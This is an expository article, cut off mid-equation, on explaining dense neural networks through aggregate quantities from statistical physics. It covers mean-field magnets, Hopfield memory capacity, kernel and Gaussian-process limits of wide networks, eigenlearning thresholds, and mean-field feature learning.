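# Aggregate and statistical-mechanics explanations of densely connected neural networks

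## Dense networks, circuit explanations and aggregate quantities

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes until the function performs some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody chooses those values by hand, so researchers have to work out afterwards how a trained network does its task. They usually look for a handful of components, each with a recognisable job, that together produce the behaviour. This approach fails in some networks, or regions of networks, where nearly every unit affects nearly every other and no short list of components accounts for the result.

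Physicists faced a similar difficulty with gases and magnets, and responded by describing the whole system through a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, instead of following individual molecules. Several research programmes now try the same with neural networks. Researchers have not settled how much such a description explains about a particular network, or whether it is reliable enough for checking a model for dangerous behaviour.

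### Layers, weights and circuits

The plainest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron. It takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies every number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common such function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. In the notation of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a network with two hidden layers is

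M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where x is the input, each W is the table of weights between one layer and the next, and φ is the fixed function. The width of a layer is its number of neurons. One of the networks that Wu and colleagues tested has four hidden layers of width 256, which makes five tables of 256 by 256, or 327,680 weights. Language models contain many much larger blocks of the same kind.

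A circuit explanation describes a behaviour as a small graph of named parts and their connections. Suppose a language model continues "Anna gave Ben a book, so Ben thanked" with "Anna". A circuit explanation might include one part that picks out the names, another that marks the name occurring twice, and another that copies the remaining name to the output. To support it, a researcher would switch off the rest of the model and show that the named parts still produce "Anna".

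That last step fails in a dense network, meaning a network, or part of one, in which most units affect most others, so that few connections can be removed without changing the behaviour. The graph is too large to study whole, since about 4.3 billion routes lead from any one input number to any one output number in the 256-wide network. A researcher could delete the idle routes and study the rest if most were idle, but the variance is spread over many connections when the inputs are independent and the weights are drawn at random from a bell curve, as Wu and colleagues do. The strongest 1% of the connections into a first-layer neuron then account for only about 8% of the variance of its summed input, the strongest 10% for about 44%, and the strongest half for 93%.

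Removing any single connection from such a network changes almost nothing, but removing many together can change its behavior. A diagram of all 327,680 connections would be accurate, but it would only reproduce the network in another form. Random weights are an extreme case. Training can concentrate a task in a few neurons, and how often it does so has to be measured.

### Macro-variables and order parameters

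The alternative is to describe the network through macro-variables. A macro-variable is a quantity that is computed from very many weights or activations and helps predict behaviour without the rest of the detail. Prediction is the harder requirement to meet. For example, the mean of all the weights in a network is easy to compute but usually predicts very little.

Pressure is the standard example of a quantity that passes the test. For a gas whose molecules do not interact, the pressure equals NT/V, where N is the number of molecules, T the temperature in energy units and V the volume, and no individual molecule's position matters. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, recounts how Johannes van der Waals extended this law in 1873 by adding one correction for the space that molecules take up and another for the attraction between them. The resulting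 equation is not very accurate, but Heike Kamerlingh Onnes used it to extrapolate helium's low-temperature properties from measurements at higher temperatures, and learned enough to design the first apparatus that liquefied it. An aggregate theory can be wrong in its details and still good enough for a particular purpose, so we have to ask what purpose each theory is meant to serve.

Some macro-variables also show which regime a system is in. The physicist Lev Landau called such a quantity an order parameter. *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions* defines it as a quantity that is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. In a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, the average direction of the atomic magnets. It is zero when the material is hot and the atomic magnets point in random directions, and nonzero when the material is cool enough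 for them to line up. An order parameter for a neural network would stay near zero while the network only memorises its training examples, and move away from zero once the network has found a rule that also works on new ones.

### A magnet in which every part acts on every other

The Curie-Weiss model, a magnet made of N spins, is the simplest system in which all of this can be worked out. Each spin is +1 or −1, and each acts on every other with the same strength. *The Curie-Weiss model* (Kirsch, 2019) gives an elementary treatment. The two quantities that matter are the magnetisation m, which is the average of all the spins, and b, which is the coupling strength divided by the temperature. b is large when the coupling is strong or the temperature is low.

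Start with one spin in a fixed magnetic field h. The odds of +1 against −1 are e^h to e^(−h), so the average value of the spin is tanh(h), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. In the magnet there is no outside field. What acts on each spin is the combined pull of all the others, which comes to b times their average. With very many spins that average hardly fluctuates, and leaving one spin out of it makes no visible difference, so one can put the single number m in its place. Every spin then has the average value tanh(bm). But m is itself the average of the spins, and the two have to agree:

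m = tanh(bm).

This is a self-consistency equation because the units' responses must reproduce the combined effect they respond to. A theory built this way is called a mean-field theory.

The equation is easy to solve by guessing a value of m, computing tanh(bm), and repeatedly feeding the result back in. At b = 0.8, a guess of 0.5 gives 0.38, then 0.29, then 0.23, and the sequence shrinks to zero, meaning that the magnet has no overall direction. At b = 1.5, the same guess gives 0.64, 0.74, 0.80 and 0.84, and settles at about 0.86. Starting from −0.5 leads to −0.86, so the magnet can line up either way. Zero still solves the equation at b = 1.5, but it is unstable because each repetition multiplies a small deviation from zero by about 1.5. The behaviour changes at b = 1.

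In a magnet with finitely many spins, the magnetisation fluctuates around these values. At b = 0.8, Kirsch's formula for its variance, 1/((1 − b)N), gives 5/N. At b = 1.5, on the other side of the transition, a formula restated in Deb and Mukherjee's *Fluctuations in Mean-Field Ising models* (2020) gives a variance of about 0.43/N around whichever of the two values the magnetisation is near. With 10,000 spins, the typical deviations are therefore about 0.022 and 0.007. Both shrink as one over the square root of N, so a hundred times as many spins reduces them to a tenth. Exactly at b = 1, the deviation shrinks only as one over the fourth root of N, and it is still about 0.11 with 10,000 spins. The aggregate description is therefore least precise at the transition, which is often the point of most interest.

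These formulas hold in the limit of many spins. *Concentration inequalities with exchangeable pairs (Ph.D. thesis)* shows that for any finite number of spins N, the mean squared gap between m and tanh(bm) is at most (2 + 2b)/N + b²/N². For 10,000 spins at b = 1.5, the root-mean-square gap is therefore at most about 0.022. Kadanoff's remark that, strictly speaking, only an infinite magnet has a sharp transition also applies to neural networks, which are finite. In a finite system, the order parameter changes steeply but smoothly.

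The method works here because the magnet is densely connected, which is also why the circuit explanation failed. Each spin receives N − 1 tiny random pushes, and their sum is nearly constant. The spins also stay almost independent. By Kirsch's results, the correlation between any two spins at b = 0.8 is about 4/N, or 0.0004 in a magnet of 10,000 spins.

### What goes wrong when each part has few neighbours

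In the two-dimensional Ising model, which Lars Onsager solved exactly in 1944, spins sit on a square grid and each acts only on its four nearest neighbours. Applying the same averaging argument to four neighbours instead of all the other spins gives a critical temperature of 4 in units of the coupling. *The Hobbyhorse of Magnetic Systems* (Ibarra-García-Padilla, Poveda-Cuevas and Malanche-Flores, 2016) reports the exact value as 2.269. The averaging argument also gives the wrong magnetisation. At a temperature of 3, the self-consistency equation gives about 0.78, but the true magnetisation is zero.

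This happens because the average of four spins fluctuates a great deal, so replacing it with a constant leaves out most of the behaviour. The argument also ignores the strong correlations between neighbouring spins. In a one-dimensional chain, it predicts an ordered phase at temperatures above zero where none exists, because, as Kadanoff explains, thermal fluctuations always break the alignment somewhere along the chain. The approximation improves when each spin has more neighbours. The comparison below uses the grid figures from Ibarra-García-Padilla and colleagues and the cubic-lattice figures from *Two stroke Pumping Technique for Many-Body Systems* (2026), converted to temperatures.

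| Arrangement of spins | Neighbours per spin | Critical temperature from averaging | Actual critical temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 2 | 2 | no transition above zero |
| Square grid | 4 | 4 | 2.27 |
| Cubic lattice | 6 | 6 | 4.51 |

The overestimate falls from 76% on the square grid to 33% on the cubic lattice, and it disappears when every spin acts on every other. The Bethe approximation partly corrects it by treating one spin and its immediate neighbours exactly and averaging only over the spins beyond them. On the square grid it gives a critical temperature of about 2.89, removing nearly two thirds of the error.

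The mean-field formula for a magnet's free energy, the quantity from which physicists derive the other averages, can be accurate even if not every spin is connected to every other. Deb and Mukherjee studied magnets in which each spin has roughly the same number of neighbours, d. The formula's error per spin is of order 1/d at most, so it becomes exact as d grows. But near and below the critical temperature, the fluctuations match those of the fully connected magnet only if d is much larger than the square root of N, the number of spins. For 10,000 spins, that means well over a hundred neighbours each.

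Deb and Mukherjee also give an example of a dense magnet that a single average describes poorly. The magnet is split into two unconnected halves, and every spin is connected to all the others in its own half, so each spin still has about N/2 neighbours. At b = 1.5 each half lines up independently, with a magnetisation of +0.86 or −0.86. The overall magnetisation is then near zero half of the time, even though both halves are strongly ordered, and someone who tracked only the overall average would often conclude that the magnet was disordered. Once the split is known, two averages, one for each half, describe this system as well as one describes the undivided magnet. But the single average does not reveal the split, and a neural network whose dense parts form separate groups would pose the same problem.

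### An early application to neural networks

In 1982 John Hopfield proposed a model of memory that resembles a magnet, with neurons in place of spins. Every neuron is +1 or −1 and connects to every other, and the weight between two neurons reflects how often they agree across the stored patterns. Given a damaged copy of a pattern, the network updates its neurons one after another and, if the memory works, settles close to the original. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used the full connectivity to calculate the network's behaviour by mean-field theory in the limit of many neurons. Their order parameters are the overlap with the pattern under recall (1 for perfect recall, 0 for none), the mean square of the small accidental overlaps with all the other patterns, and a measure of how firmly each neuron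 holds its value. The accidental overlaps act as noise on each neuron, and the noise grows with the number of stored patterns. Up to about 0.138 patterns per neuron, the self-consistency equations have a solution with a large overlap. At that limit the overlap is still 0.967, with 1.5% of the neurons wrong. Beyond it the solution vanishes and recall fails abruptly. For a network of 1,000 neurons, the theory therefore predicts failure at about 138 patterns from a few aggregate quantities, without tracking the roughly half a million connections individually. The calculation rests on a simplifying assumption that Amit and colleagues knew to be wrong at very low temperatures. Later refinements, which *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* reviews, moved the limit to 0.144 and then back to 0.1382 patterns per neuron.

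In Hopfield's model, a formula fixes the weights and the neurons fluctuate. Theories of modern networks more often treat the weights as the fluctuating variables, since training changes them. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the weights to spins, the training error to energy, and the randomness of the training procedure to temperature. They add that the training error is not strictly an energy, because it depends on the data and changes with the training protocol. A very large number of weights corresponds to a very large number of particles, which is why so much of the theory concerns infinitely wide networks.

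### Which average, and how strong a guarantee

"Average" can mean two different things for a neural network. An average over networks, which physicists call annealed, fixes the input and averages over random choices of the weights. One can estimate it by feeding the same photograph to a thousand randomly initialised networks and averaging their outputs. An average over inputs, which physicists call quenched, fixes the weights and averages over the inputs that one network might receive. One can estimate it by feeding a thousand photographs to that network and averaging its outputs.

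An average over random networks can differ completely from the average over inputs for one of those networks. Consider a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, random weights on the scale that Wu and colleagues use, and random inputs. The average of any output over networks is exactly zero, because positive and negative weights are equally likely. For a particular network, the average over inputs is generally not zero. Its typical size is about 0.8, and it does not shrink as the network gets wider. The average over networks is correct for the population, but it doesn't provide the number that somebody examining this particular network would want. Some quantities are nearly the same in almost every wide network, and for those the population average is informative about each network. This has to be shown separately for each quantity.

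A typical-case guarantee holds for nearly all random draws of the weights, inputs or data, while a worst-case guarantee holds for every draw. In the typical case, a large Hopfield network can recall up to about 0.138 random patterns per neuron. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) lists the conditions for this result, which include random, unbiased patterns and a number of neurons that tends to infinity. In the worst case, the network can fail with only two stored patterns. If they differ in a single neuron, their contributions to every weight on that neuron cancel, so it receives no signal from the others and the network cannot tell the two memories apart.

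Even for random patterns, the capacity depends on how many errors one accepts. Amit and colleagues found that the total number of wrong neurons goes to zero only when a network of N neurons stores fewer than N/(2 ln N) patterns. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 72 patterns, roughly half the number the network can store with 1.5% of neurons wrong. According to *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026), mathematicians have since proved that at least N/(2 ln N) patterns can be recalled without error.

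Most aggregate theories offer typical-case results because a worst-case guarantee has to cover contrived cases that may never arise. Huang and Deng note that the guarantees of classical learning theory often fail to explain how large networks behave in practice. But a typical-case result may give no information about a particular network. For example, the method of Wu and colleagues estimates an average over inputs for one given network, but their theorems bound the error only on average over randomly drawn weights. A safety auditor has a single network with trained rather than random weights, and may be looking for the inputs on which it behaves atypically.

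## Theory of infinitely wide networks whose hidden features stay fixed

A neural network is easiest to describe in aggregate when its layers are infinitely wide. This limit takes several forms, depending on how the weights and training steps scale with the width. In one widely studied form, called the fixed-feature limit or the kernel or lazy regime, the hidden layers barely change during training, and the theory can be solved completely. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) count kernel regression among their field's solvable settings, which they compare to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics.

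### Why a wide random network is a Gaussian process

This derivation uses the network M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), where φ is ReLU. The weights are independent Gaussian random variables with mean zero and variance 2/N, where N is the number of inputs to the layer. The factor of 2 compensates for ReLU, which halves the signal's mean square at each hidden layer. All averages are over random draws of the weights.

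A first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of fixed inputs, with independent Gaussian weights. This sum is Gaussian at any width because sums of independent Gaussian variables are Gaussian. The neuron's sums for two inputs x and x′ have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between x and x′. Different neurons have separate weights, so their sums are independent.

A second-layer neuron adds up N terms, each the product of a new weight and a first-layer activation. The terms are independent and identically distributed, and each contributes little, so by the central limit theorem their sum approaches a Gaussian as N grows. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the activations are not Gaussian, but the theorem does not require them to be. The sums for several inputs become jointly Gaussian in the same limit, with mean zero and covariance 2E[φ(z)φ(z′)] for inputs x and x′. Here z and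 z′ are the sums in a first-layer neuron for those two inputs, and E is the average over weights.

Two second-layer neurons receive the same first-layer activations but weight them independently, so they are uncorrelated. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent. In the infinite-width limit, the second layer therefore has the same properties as the first, and the argument repeats up to the output. The output is then a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian process is fully determined by its means and covariances. Here the means are zero, so only the covariances matter. They are given by the kernel, a table of how similarly a layer of the network represents each pair of inputs.

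Radford Neal found this result for one hidden layer in the 1990s, and *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended it to deep networks. Their main derivation makes the layers infinitely wide one after another, a restriction that *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out. Hanin (2026), in *Neural Networks*, sketches a proof that widens all the layers together. Given the activations of one layer, the next layer is exactly Gaussian at any width, and its covariance is an average over the N neurons in the layer below. That average is random, but its fluctuations vanish as N grows.

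This average over neurons plays the same role as the magnetisation in the Curie-Weiss magnet. For two perpendicular inputs of standard length, the first hidden layer's kernel entry is 0.32, and individual networks typically deviate from this by about 0.06 at width 256 and 0.01 at width 10,000. Wide random networks therefore have nearly the same kernel, although their outputs differ. The magnet needed a self-consistency equation because its spins all act on one another, but signals in a random network travel only forwards, so each layer's kernel can be computed directly from the previous layer's.

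### How the similarity of two inputs changes with depth

For ReLU the average has a closed form. Suppose that two inputs of equal length produce sums with correlation c in one layer. In the next layer the correlation is

c′ = (√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c))/π.

*Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Frostig and Singer, 2016) lists this formula beside those for other activation functions. Perpendicular inputs start with correlation c = 0. Applying the formula once gives 1/π, or about 0.32, and further steps give 0.49, 0.60, 0.68 and 0.74. After ten steps the correlation is 0.87.

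Perpendicular inputs become similar because ReLU activations are never negative. *Central limit theorems for the outputs of fully convolutional neural networks* (2026) separates the similarity into a part from the average activation and a part from the covariance. A ReLU neuron that receives a standard Gaussian sum has an average activation of 1/√(2π), whichever input produced the sum. At c = 0 the two activations have no covariance, so the whole similarity of 0.32 comes from this shared positive average. Each later layer makes the inputs more similar, and in the limit of many layers the network maps all inputs of the same length to the same random output. Daniely and colleagues show that the kernel of a fully connected network degenerates in this way or a similar one for any non-linear activation function.

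With tanh in place of ReLU there are two regimes, which depend on the variances of the weights and of the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum). In the ordered regime, every pair of inputs ends up with correlation 1. In the chaotic regime, even similar inputs drift apart and settle at a correlation below 1. The gap between 1 and the final correlation is therefore an order parameter, which is zero in the ordered regime and positive in the chaotic one. Lee and colleagues used the resulting kernels to classify images and found the best accuracy near the boundary between the regimes, where information about the inputs persists through the most layers.

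### Training as regression with a fixed kernel

So far the network has not learned anything. To follow training, let f(x) be the network's output and define

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w),

where the sum runs over all weights w. This is the neural tangent kernel. It measures how far a change of weights that alters the output at x′ also alters the output at x. In one small training step of size s on the squared error, the output at x changes by

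−s Σ Θ(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

where the sum now runs over the training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. This holds for any network, but normally Θ changes as the weights do.

In the fixed-feature limit, Θ stays constant during training. Hanin explains why for one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is the sum of their contributions divided by √N. At the start of training, Θ is an average of the N neurons' independent contributions, so it hardly varies between wide networks. During training, each neuron needs to move only by an amount of order 1/√N. All N movements push the output in a useful direction, so even after the division by √N they add up to a change of order one. At width 10,000, a typical hidden neuron's input sum moves by about 1% of its initial size while the output changes completely. Because the neurons change so little, the derivatives in Θ stay almost the same.

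With Θ fixed, each training step is linear in the outputs, and one can write down where training ends. If f₀ is the output before training, the final output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)),

where X stands for all the training inputs and y for their labels. This is kernel regression, an old statistical method that predicts a new label from the labels of similar examples. In the simplest case there is one training example with label 1, and f₀ is zero. The prediction for a new input is then its similarity to that example, Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁). For ReLU networks Θ has its own recursion: multiply the previous layer's Θ by (π − arccos c)/π and add c′. With two hidden layers and perpendicular inputs of equal length, the similarity comes to 0.23, and that is the network's prediction.

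The theory's macro-variables are the entries of two kernel matrices; individual weights and hidden neurons are not among them. The Gaussian-process kernel gives the distribution of the outputs before training, and the tangent kernel determines how training changes them. For a fully connected ReLU network, both kernels follow from the depth, the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them.

With a thousand training examples, however, each table has 500,500 separate entries, more than the 327,680 weights of the network that Wu and colleagues tested. Ringel (2025), in *Field theory approach to DNNs, a potential common language*, gives a general reason to expect exact predictions to require many quantities. If easily solved equations gave the outputs of a network trained on a particular dataset, nobody would need to train the network, which seems too good to be true. Kernel regression is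 consistent with this argument because its exact solution requires inverting a table with one row per training example. A theory that uses fewer quantities has to give up individual predictions and describe the network's average performance over possible training sets instead.

### The learning threshold

The shorter description starts by splitting the kernel into modes. A mode is a pattern over the space of inputs, and any function the network might have to learn is a sum of modes. For inputs on a circle, the modes are waves of different frequencies. Each mode has an eigenvalue Lᵢ, which measures how strongly the kernel weights that pattern. In typical networks, the slowly varying patterns have the largest eigenvalues.

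Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive how much of each mode a network learns from n examples. On average over training sets, the prediction contains a fraction

Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + k)

of whatever the target function has in mode i. The threshold k is the same for all modes. The network learns modes far above k almost completely and those far below it hardly at all. Without added noise, k solves

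n = Σ Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + k).

The left-hand side comes from a conservation law. Noise-free kernel regression projects the target onto a space with one dimension for each of the n examples, so the learned fractions of the modes must add up to exactly n. If one mode's fraction rises while n is fixed, the total for the other modes must fall.

This is again a mean-field theory, because the threshold sums up the competition that a mode faces from all the others, and their learned fractions in turn determine the threshold. Simon and colleagues justify using one k for all modes by removing a single mode and showing that this barely affects the rest, much as a single spin can be left out of the magnet's average. The conservation law is exact, but the formula for the fractions assumes that the modes' values on random inputs behave like independent Gaussian variables. Earlier work, beginning with studies of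 Gaussian-process learning curves in the late 1990s, had reached equivalent results with more complicated mathematics.

The formula agreed well with experiments on trained networks with four hidden layers of width 500, and in one task the agreement held down to width 20. The targets included patterns on circles, spheres and hypercubes, as well as pairs of image classes. Simon and colleagues did not test large datasets with more structured kernels, but they cite other work in which similar equations succeeded in that setting. Ringel sets a stricter condition for the Gaussian-process limit itself, which is that the width must be far greater than the number of training examples, and calls this very unrealistic.

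### Replacing the weak modes by noise

Suppose that a kernel has 10 strong modes with eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak modes with eigenvalue 0.001, and that there are 50 training examples. The threshold then solves

50 = 10/(1 + k) + 1/(0.001 + k),

which gives k ≈ 0.024. The network learns about 98% of each strong mode and 4% of each weak one. Together the weak modes still take up about 40 of the 50 available units, spread so thinly that none of them is learned to any useful degree.

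They can be removed from the description without much loss. If the regression allows for noise of variance v in the labels, the equation for the threshold becomes

n = Σ Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + k) + v/k.

A mode far below the threshold contributes Lᵢ/(Lᵢ + k), which is nearly Lᵢ/k. Together, the weak modes therefore contribute about the sum of their eigenvalues divided by k, which has the same form as the noise term. In the example, 1,000 modes with eigenvalue 0.001 act as noise of variance 1. This is coarse-graining, which discards the fine detail but keeps its net effect on the quantities of interest.

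The table compares the two descriptions for a target with total variance 1, a tenth of which lies in the weak modes. The shorter description treats that tenth as random noise in the labels. The test errors follow from the formula of Simon and colleagues.

| Examples | Description | Threshold k | Strong modes learned | Weak modes learned | Mean squared test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All 1,010 modes | 0.0239 | 97.7% | 4.0% | 0.119 |
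| 50 | 10 modes and noise | 0.0248 | 97.6% | none | 0.124 |
| 500 | All 1,010 modes | 0.0010 | 99.9% | 49% | 0.052 |
| 500 | 10 modes and noise | 0.0020 | 99.8% | none | 0.102 |

With 50 examples, a description with ten modes and one noise term is almost as accurate as the full list of modes. With 500 examples, the threshold has fallen to the level of the weak modes, and the network learns about half of each. The shorter description still gets the strong modes right but predicts about twice the correct test error. Whether a detail can be treated as noise therefore depends on the amount of data as well as on the network.

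*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, 2024) turns this replacement into a systematic procedure. Renormalisation is a method from physics that removes the finest details of a system a little at a time and adjusts the remaining parameters after each step. Here the details are the modes with the smallest eigenvalues. Removing a thin slice of them leaves a theory of the same form, with the noise variance increased by the sum of the removed eigenvalues. The whole process can therefore be tracked through the noise variance alone, which equals its original value plus the sum of all the eigenvalues removed so far.

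The natural place to stop is the first mode that can be learned from the data, where the eigenvalue equals the accumulated noise divided by n. For 50 examples, that level is 1/50 = 0.02, well above the weak eigenvalues of 0.001 and well below the strong ones. Using this level as the threshold gives 98.0% for the strong modes, compared with 97.7% from the full equation. For 500 examples, the level is 0.002, only twice the weak eigenvalues, so the weak modes are no longer negligible.

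At each step, the removed slice must be small compared with the noise already present. The simple addition rule also depends on the modes being Gaussian. When Howard and colleagues allow the modes to be weakly non-Gaussian, the strength of the noise varies with the input, so a single number can no longer describe it.

The same reasoning explains why test error can fall as a power of the amount of data. In many real datasets, the i-th eigenvalue falls roughly as i to the power −(1 + α), for some positive α. The modes beyond the i-th then add up to noise proportional to i to the power −α. Comparing this noise with the i-th eigenvalue shows that the number of learnable modes grows in proportion to n. If the target has the same spectrum as the kernel, the test error falls as n to the power −α. For α = 0.5, a hundred times as much data cuts the error to a tenth. Howard and colleagues call their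 argument for the noise-free case heuristic, but it gives the same exponent as the self-consistency equation.

### What the fixed-feature limit leaves out

The kernel depends on the inputs, the architecture and the scale of the initial weights, but not on the labels. Two such networks trained on the same photographs, one to tell cats from dogs and the other to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, would have essentially the same hidden layers. Hanin considers this a serious limitation on what the theory can explain, since learning features from data is a hallmark of successful networks. The theory is of little use for understanding what a trained network represents internally, because in this limit training barely changes the randomly initialised hidden layers.

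In early comparisons, fixed features did not seem to reduce accuracy much. Lee and colleagues compared Gaussian-process predictions with those of trained, fully connected ReLU networks. With 50,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST, the Gaussian process classified 98.8% of the test images correctly and the best trained network 98.6%. With 45,000 colour photographs from CIFAR-10, the figures were 55.7% and 53.1%. But fully connected networks are poorly suited to photographs, and image networks with a better architecture had passed 90% on CIFAR-10 well before then. The comparison shows that the infinite-width limit can describe fully connected networks like these, but it shows much less about networks that depend on learned features.

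Fixed features make some functions much harder to learn. One example is the parity of a string of d bits, which records whether the number of ones is odd or even. A small layered network can compute parity by combining the bits two at a time. In the fixed-feature limit of a fully connected network, however, parity is among the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, and about 2^(d−1) other modes have eigenvalues at least as large. Simon and colleagues use the conservation law to prove that, for odd d, the mean squared error is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))² as long as the number of examples n is below 2^(d−1). For 21 bits, reducing the error below a quarter of what always guessing zero would give takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

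Ringel gives a milder example in which learned features would help. The target is a linear function of the input along one hidden direction plus a small cubic function along the same direction. Kernel regression learns the two parts separately, and the number of examples it needs for the cubic part grows as the cube of the input dimension. A network that can change its features may use the easy linear part to find the direction, which reduces the cubic part to a one-dimensional problem. Huang and Deng report that theorists have shifted their attention to networks that learn features, which need a different infinite-width limit.

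Real networks also have finite width, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Hanin illustrates this with a random network that has no activation function. Each layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N, where N is the width. The logarithms of these factors add up, and the variance of their sum is about twice the depth divided by the width. At width 256, the squared length typically varies by about 18% after four layers, but by a factor of about 2.7 in either direction after 128 layers. Activation functions change the constants, but the ratio of depth to width still controls the leading departures from Gaussian behaviour, so a very wide network can still be far from the infinite-width limit if it is deep enough.

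Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, measured the effect on the similarity of two inputs by passing a pair 0.1 radians apart through 5,000 random ReLU networks of width 256. The infinite-width recursion predicts that the angle shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to depth and is the same in every network. In the simulations, the angle shrank faster and varied from network to network. Their corrected formula, which matched the simulations closely, adds a term of about 2/N per layer, where N is the width, and makes the angle eventually shrink exponentially. After 100 layers of width 256, it gives a typical angle of 0.034 radians, compared with 0.048 from the infinite-width recursion. Wu and colleagues tested a four-layer network of the same width, whose depth-to-width ratio is only 0.016, so such corrections are small there at initialisation.

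## Theory of infinitely wide networks that learn features

An infinitely wide network can learn features if each neuron contributes less to the output. In the fixed-feature limit, the output is a sum over N neurons divided by √N, and tiny coordinated changes in the neurons are enough to change it. Dividing by N instead makes the output an average over neurons, which changes substantially only if typical neurons do. Huang and Deng note that this choice also requires rescaling the learning rate. In this limit, called the mean-field limit, the hidden layers learn from the labels.

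### An average over neurons

The difference already appears in a network with one input, fixed at 1, and no activation function. Each hidden neuron has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a, and the output f is the average of the products aw. The weights start as independent standard Gaussian variables, so f starts near zero. Suppose that the target is 3. With small training steps, every neuron follows

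da/dt = (3 − f)w and dw/dt = (3 − f)a.

The neurons affect one another only through the error 3 − f, which is the same for all of them. As a result, a + w grows by the same factor in every neuron, and a − w shrinks by that factor. If we plot each neuron as a point with coordinates w and a, the neurons form a round cloud at the start. Training stretches the cloud along one diagonal and squeezes it along the other until the average of aw reaches 3. The table gives the final stretch for both scalings, ignoring random fluctuations at the start.

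| Width N | Stretch if the sum is divided by √N | Stretch if the sum is divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.16 | 2.48 |
| 10,000 | 1.015 | 2.48 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0015 | 2.48 |

The distribution of the neurons' parameters keeps its initial shape in the fixed-feature limit. In the mean-field limit, its shape changes by the same amount at every large width, and the distribution describes the network better than any list of its neurons.

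Let H be the average of w², which is the hidden layer's kernel entry for this input. H² − f² stays equal to 1 throughout training, so H rises from 1 to √10, about 3.16. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, solve a more general version with any number of perpendicular training inputs and an adjustable strength of feature learning, γ. Their output is the average over neurons divided by γ. The kernel grows from 1 to √(1 + γ²y²) in the direction of the labels, where y is the Euclidean norm of the label vector, and stays the same in every other direction. In the fixed-feature limit, γ = 0, the kernel does not grow.

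### How training moves the population

Several groups published the mean-field limit for one hidden layer in 2018. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach, Grant Rotskoff and Eric Vanden-Eijnden, and Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos each had a version. So did Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*. Their starting point is that swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, so the error depends only on how the neurons are distributed over the possible settings of their weights. Writing θ for all the weights of one neuron, they split the mean squared error into

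error = constant + 2 × (average of V(θ)) + (average of U(θ, θ′)).

V(θ) is minus the average product of the label and the neuron's response. U(θ, θ′) is the average product of the responses of two neurons. Training moves each neuron downhill on the potential

Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + (average of U(θ, θ′) over all neurons θ′).

V pulls neurons towards responses that match the labels, and U pushes them away from responses that the population already supplies. In the limit of many neurons and small steps, the density ρ of neurons over θ follows the equation

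∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇Ψ)

in suitable units of time. The same kind of equation describes a gas whose particles drift in a field that they generate together. Mei and colleagues use this comparison to explain why training can still get stuck. The error is a convex function of the density, so a density that could change in any way would always find the minimum. But neurons have to move continuously, like particles, and cannot jump to the settings where they would be useful.

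In one test, a network had to tell apart two Gaussian clouds of points with the same centre and different spreads. It had 800 neurons with 40 inputs each, for a total of 32,000 incoming weights. The task looks the same from every direction, so the theory needs only the distribution of one quantity, the length of a neuron's weight vector. The predicted distribution closely matched the histogram of the trained neurons at successive times. In a harder version, only 60 of 320 input dimensions carried information, and the theory used the distribution of four quantities per neuron. The theory reproduced the error curve, including long flat stretches where training seemed to have stalled.

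The theory also predicted a training failure. Mei and colleagues replaced the activation function with one that first falls and then rises, and trained from two initial weight scales. One run reached a small error and the other stayed at a large one, and the equation for the distribution of lengths matched both runs. Predicting a failure is more useful to an auditor than a good average fit, but the task was artificial, and the theorists chose it for its symmetry.

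The proven error bounds guarantee much less accuracy than these experiments show. They contain a factor of at least √(D/N), where D is the number of weights per neuron and N is the number of neurons, and another that grows exponentially with training time. For 800 neurons with 320 weights each, √(D/N) alone is 0.63. The bounds also assume that training never uses an example twice. Huang and Deng report later results for training with added random noise, where the discrepancy per neuron has one part that decays with time and another of order 1/N.

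With added noise and a penalty on large weights, the final density satisfies

ρ(θ) = exp(−βΨ(θ))/Z,

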